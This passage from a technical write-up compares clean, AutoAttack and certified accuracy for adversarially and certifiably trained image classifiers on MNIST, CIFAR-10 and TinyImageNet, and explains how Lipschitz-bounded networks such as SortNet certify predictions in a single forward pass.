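| Data and budget per pixel | Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
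| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the networks with certified training, the gap is between 0.7 and 3.3 points. AutoAttack missed a damaging perturbation on at most that share of the test images, and probably on fewer, because the verifier also runs out of time on some images that are in fact robust. A leaderboard entry from 2020 has a similarly small gap, with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proved. These results extend the solver comparison from tiny networks to considerably larger ones, but only to networks that training has made easy to analyse. Such networks may also be unusually easy to attack well.

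The adversarially trained networks do better under AutoAttack in three of the four settings, but almost nothing has been proved about them. The "about 0%" means that α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Ten images is a small sample, especially on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the attack breaks more than half of all images, so perhaps only four of the ten could have been certified. On MNIST about nine of the ten could have been certified, so the verifier's failure there is more informative.

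For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the proven range is therefore about 0% to 42%. The true value is probably close to 42%, because attacks came within a few percent of the exact distance on the tiny networks in the solver comparison, including the two-thirds that had some form of adversarial training. But this estimate is unproven and extrapolates from much smaller networks.

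The highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from networks designed to limit the Lipschitz constant, an approach that *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls the unquestioned state of the art in this setting. In SortNet, one such network, no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel can therefore lower the correct class's score by at most 8/255 and raise a rival's by at most the same amount, so a lead of more than 16/255 certifies the prediction, and a single forward pass is enough to check it. Melis and colleagues list SortNet at 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 35.84% certified accuracy for the best ReLU network.

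SortNet is proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 40.39%, and no model on the leaderboard is more than 73.71% accurate under the strongest attack on record. The true robust accuracy of the most robust of these classifiers therefore lies between those two figures.
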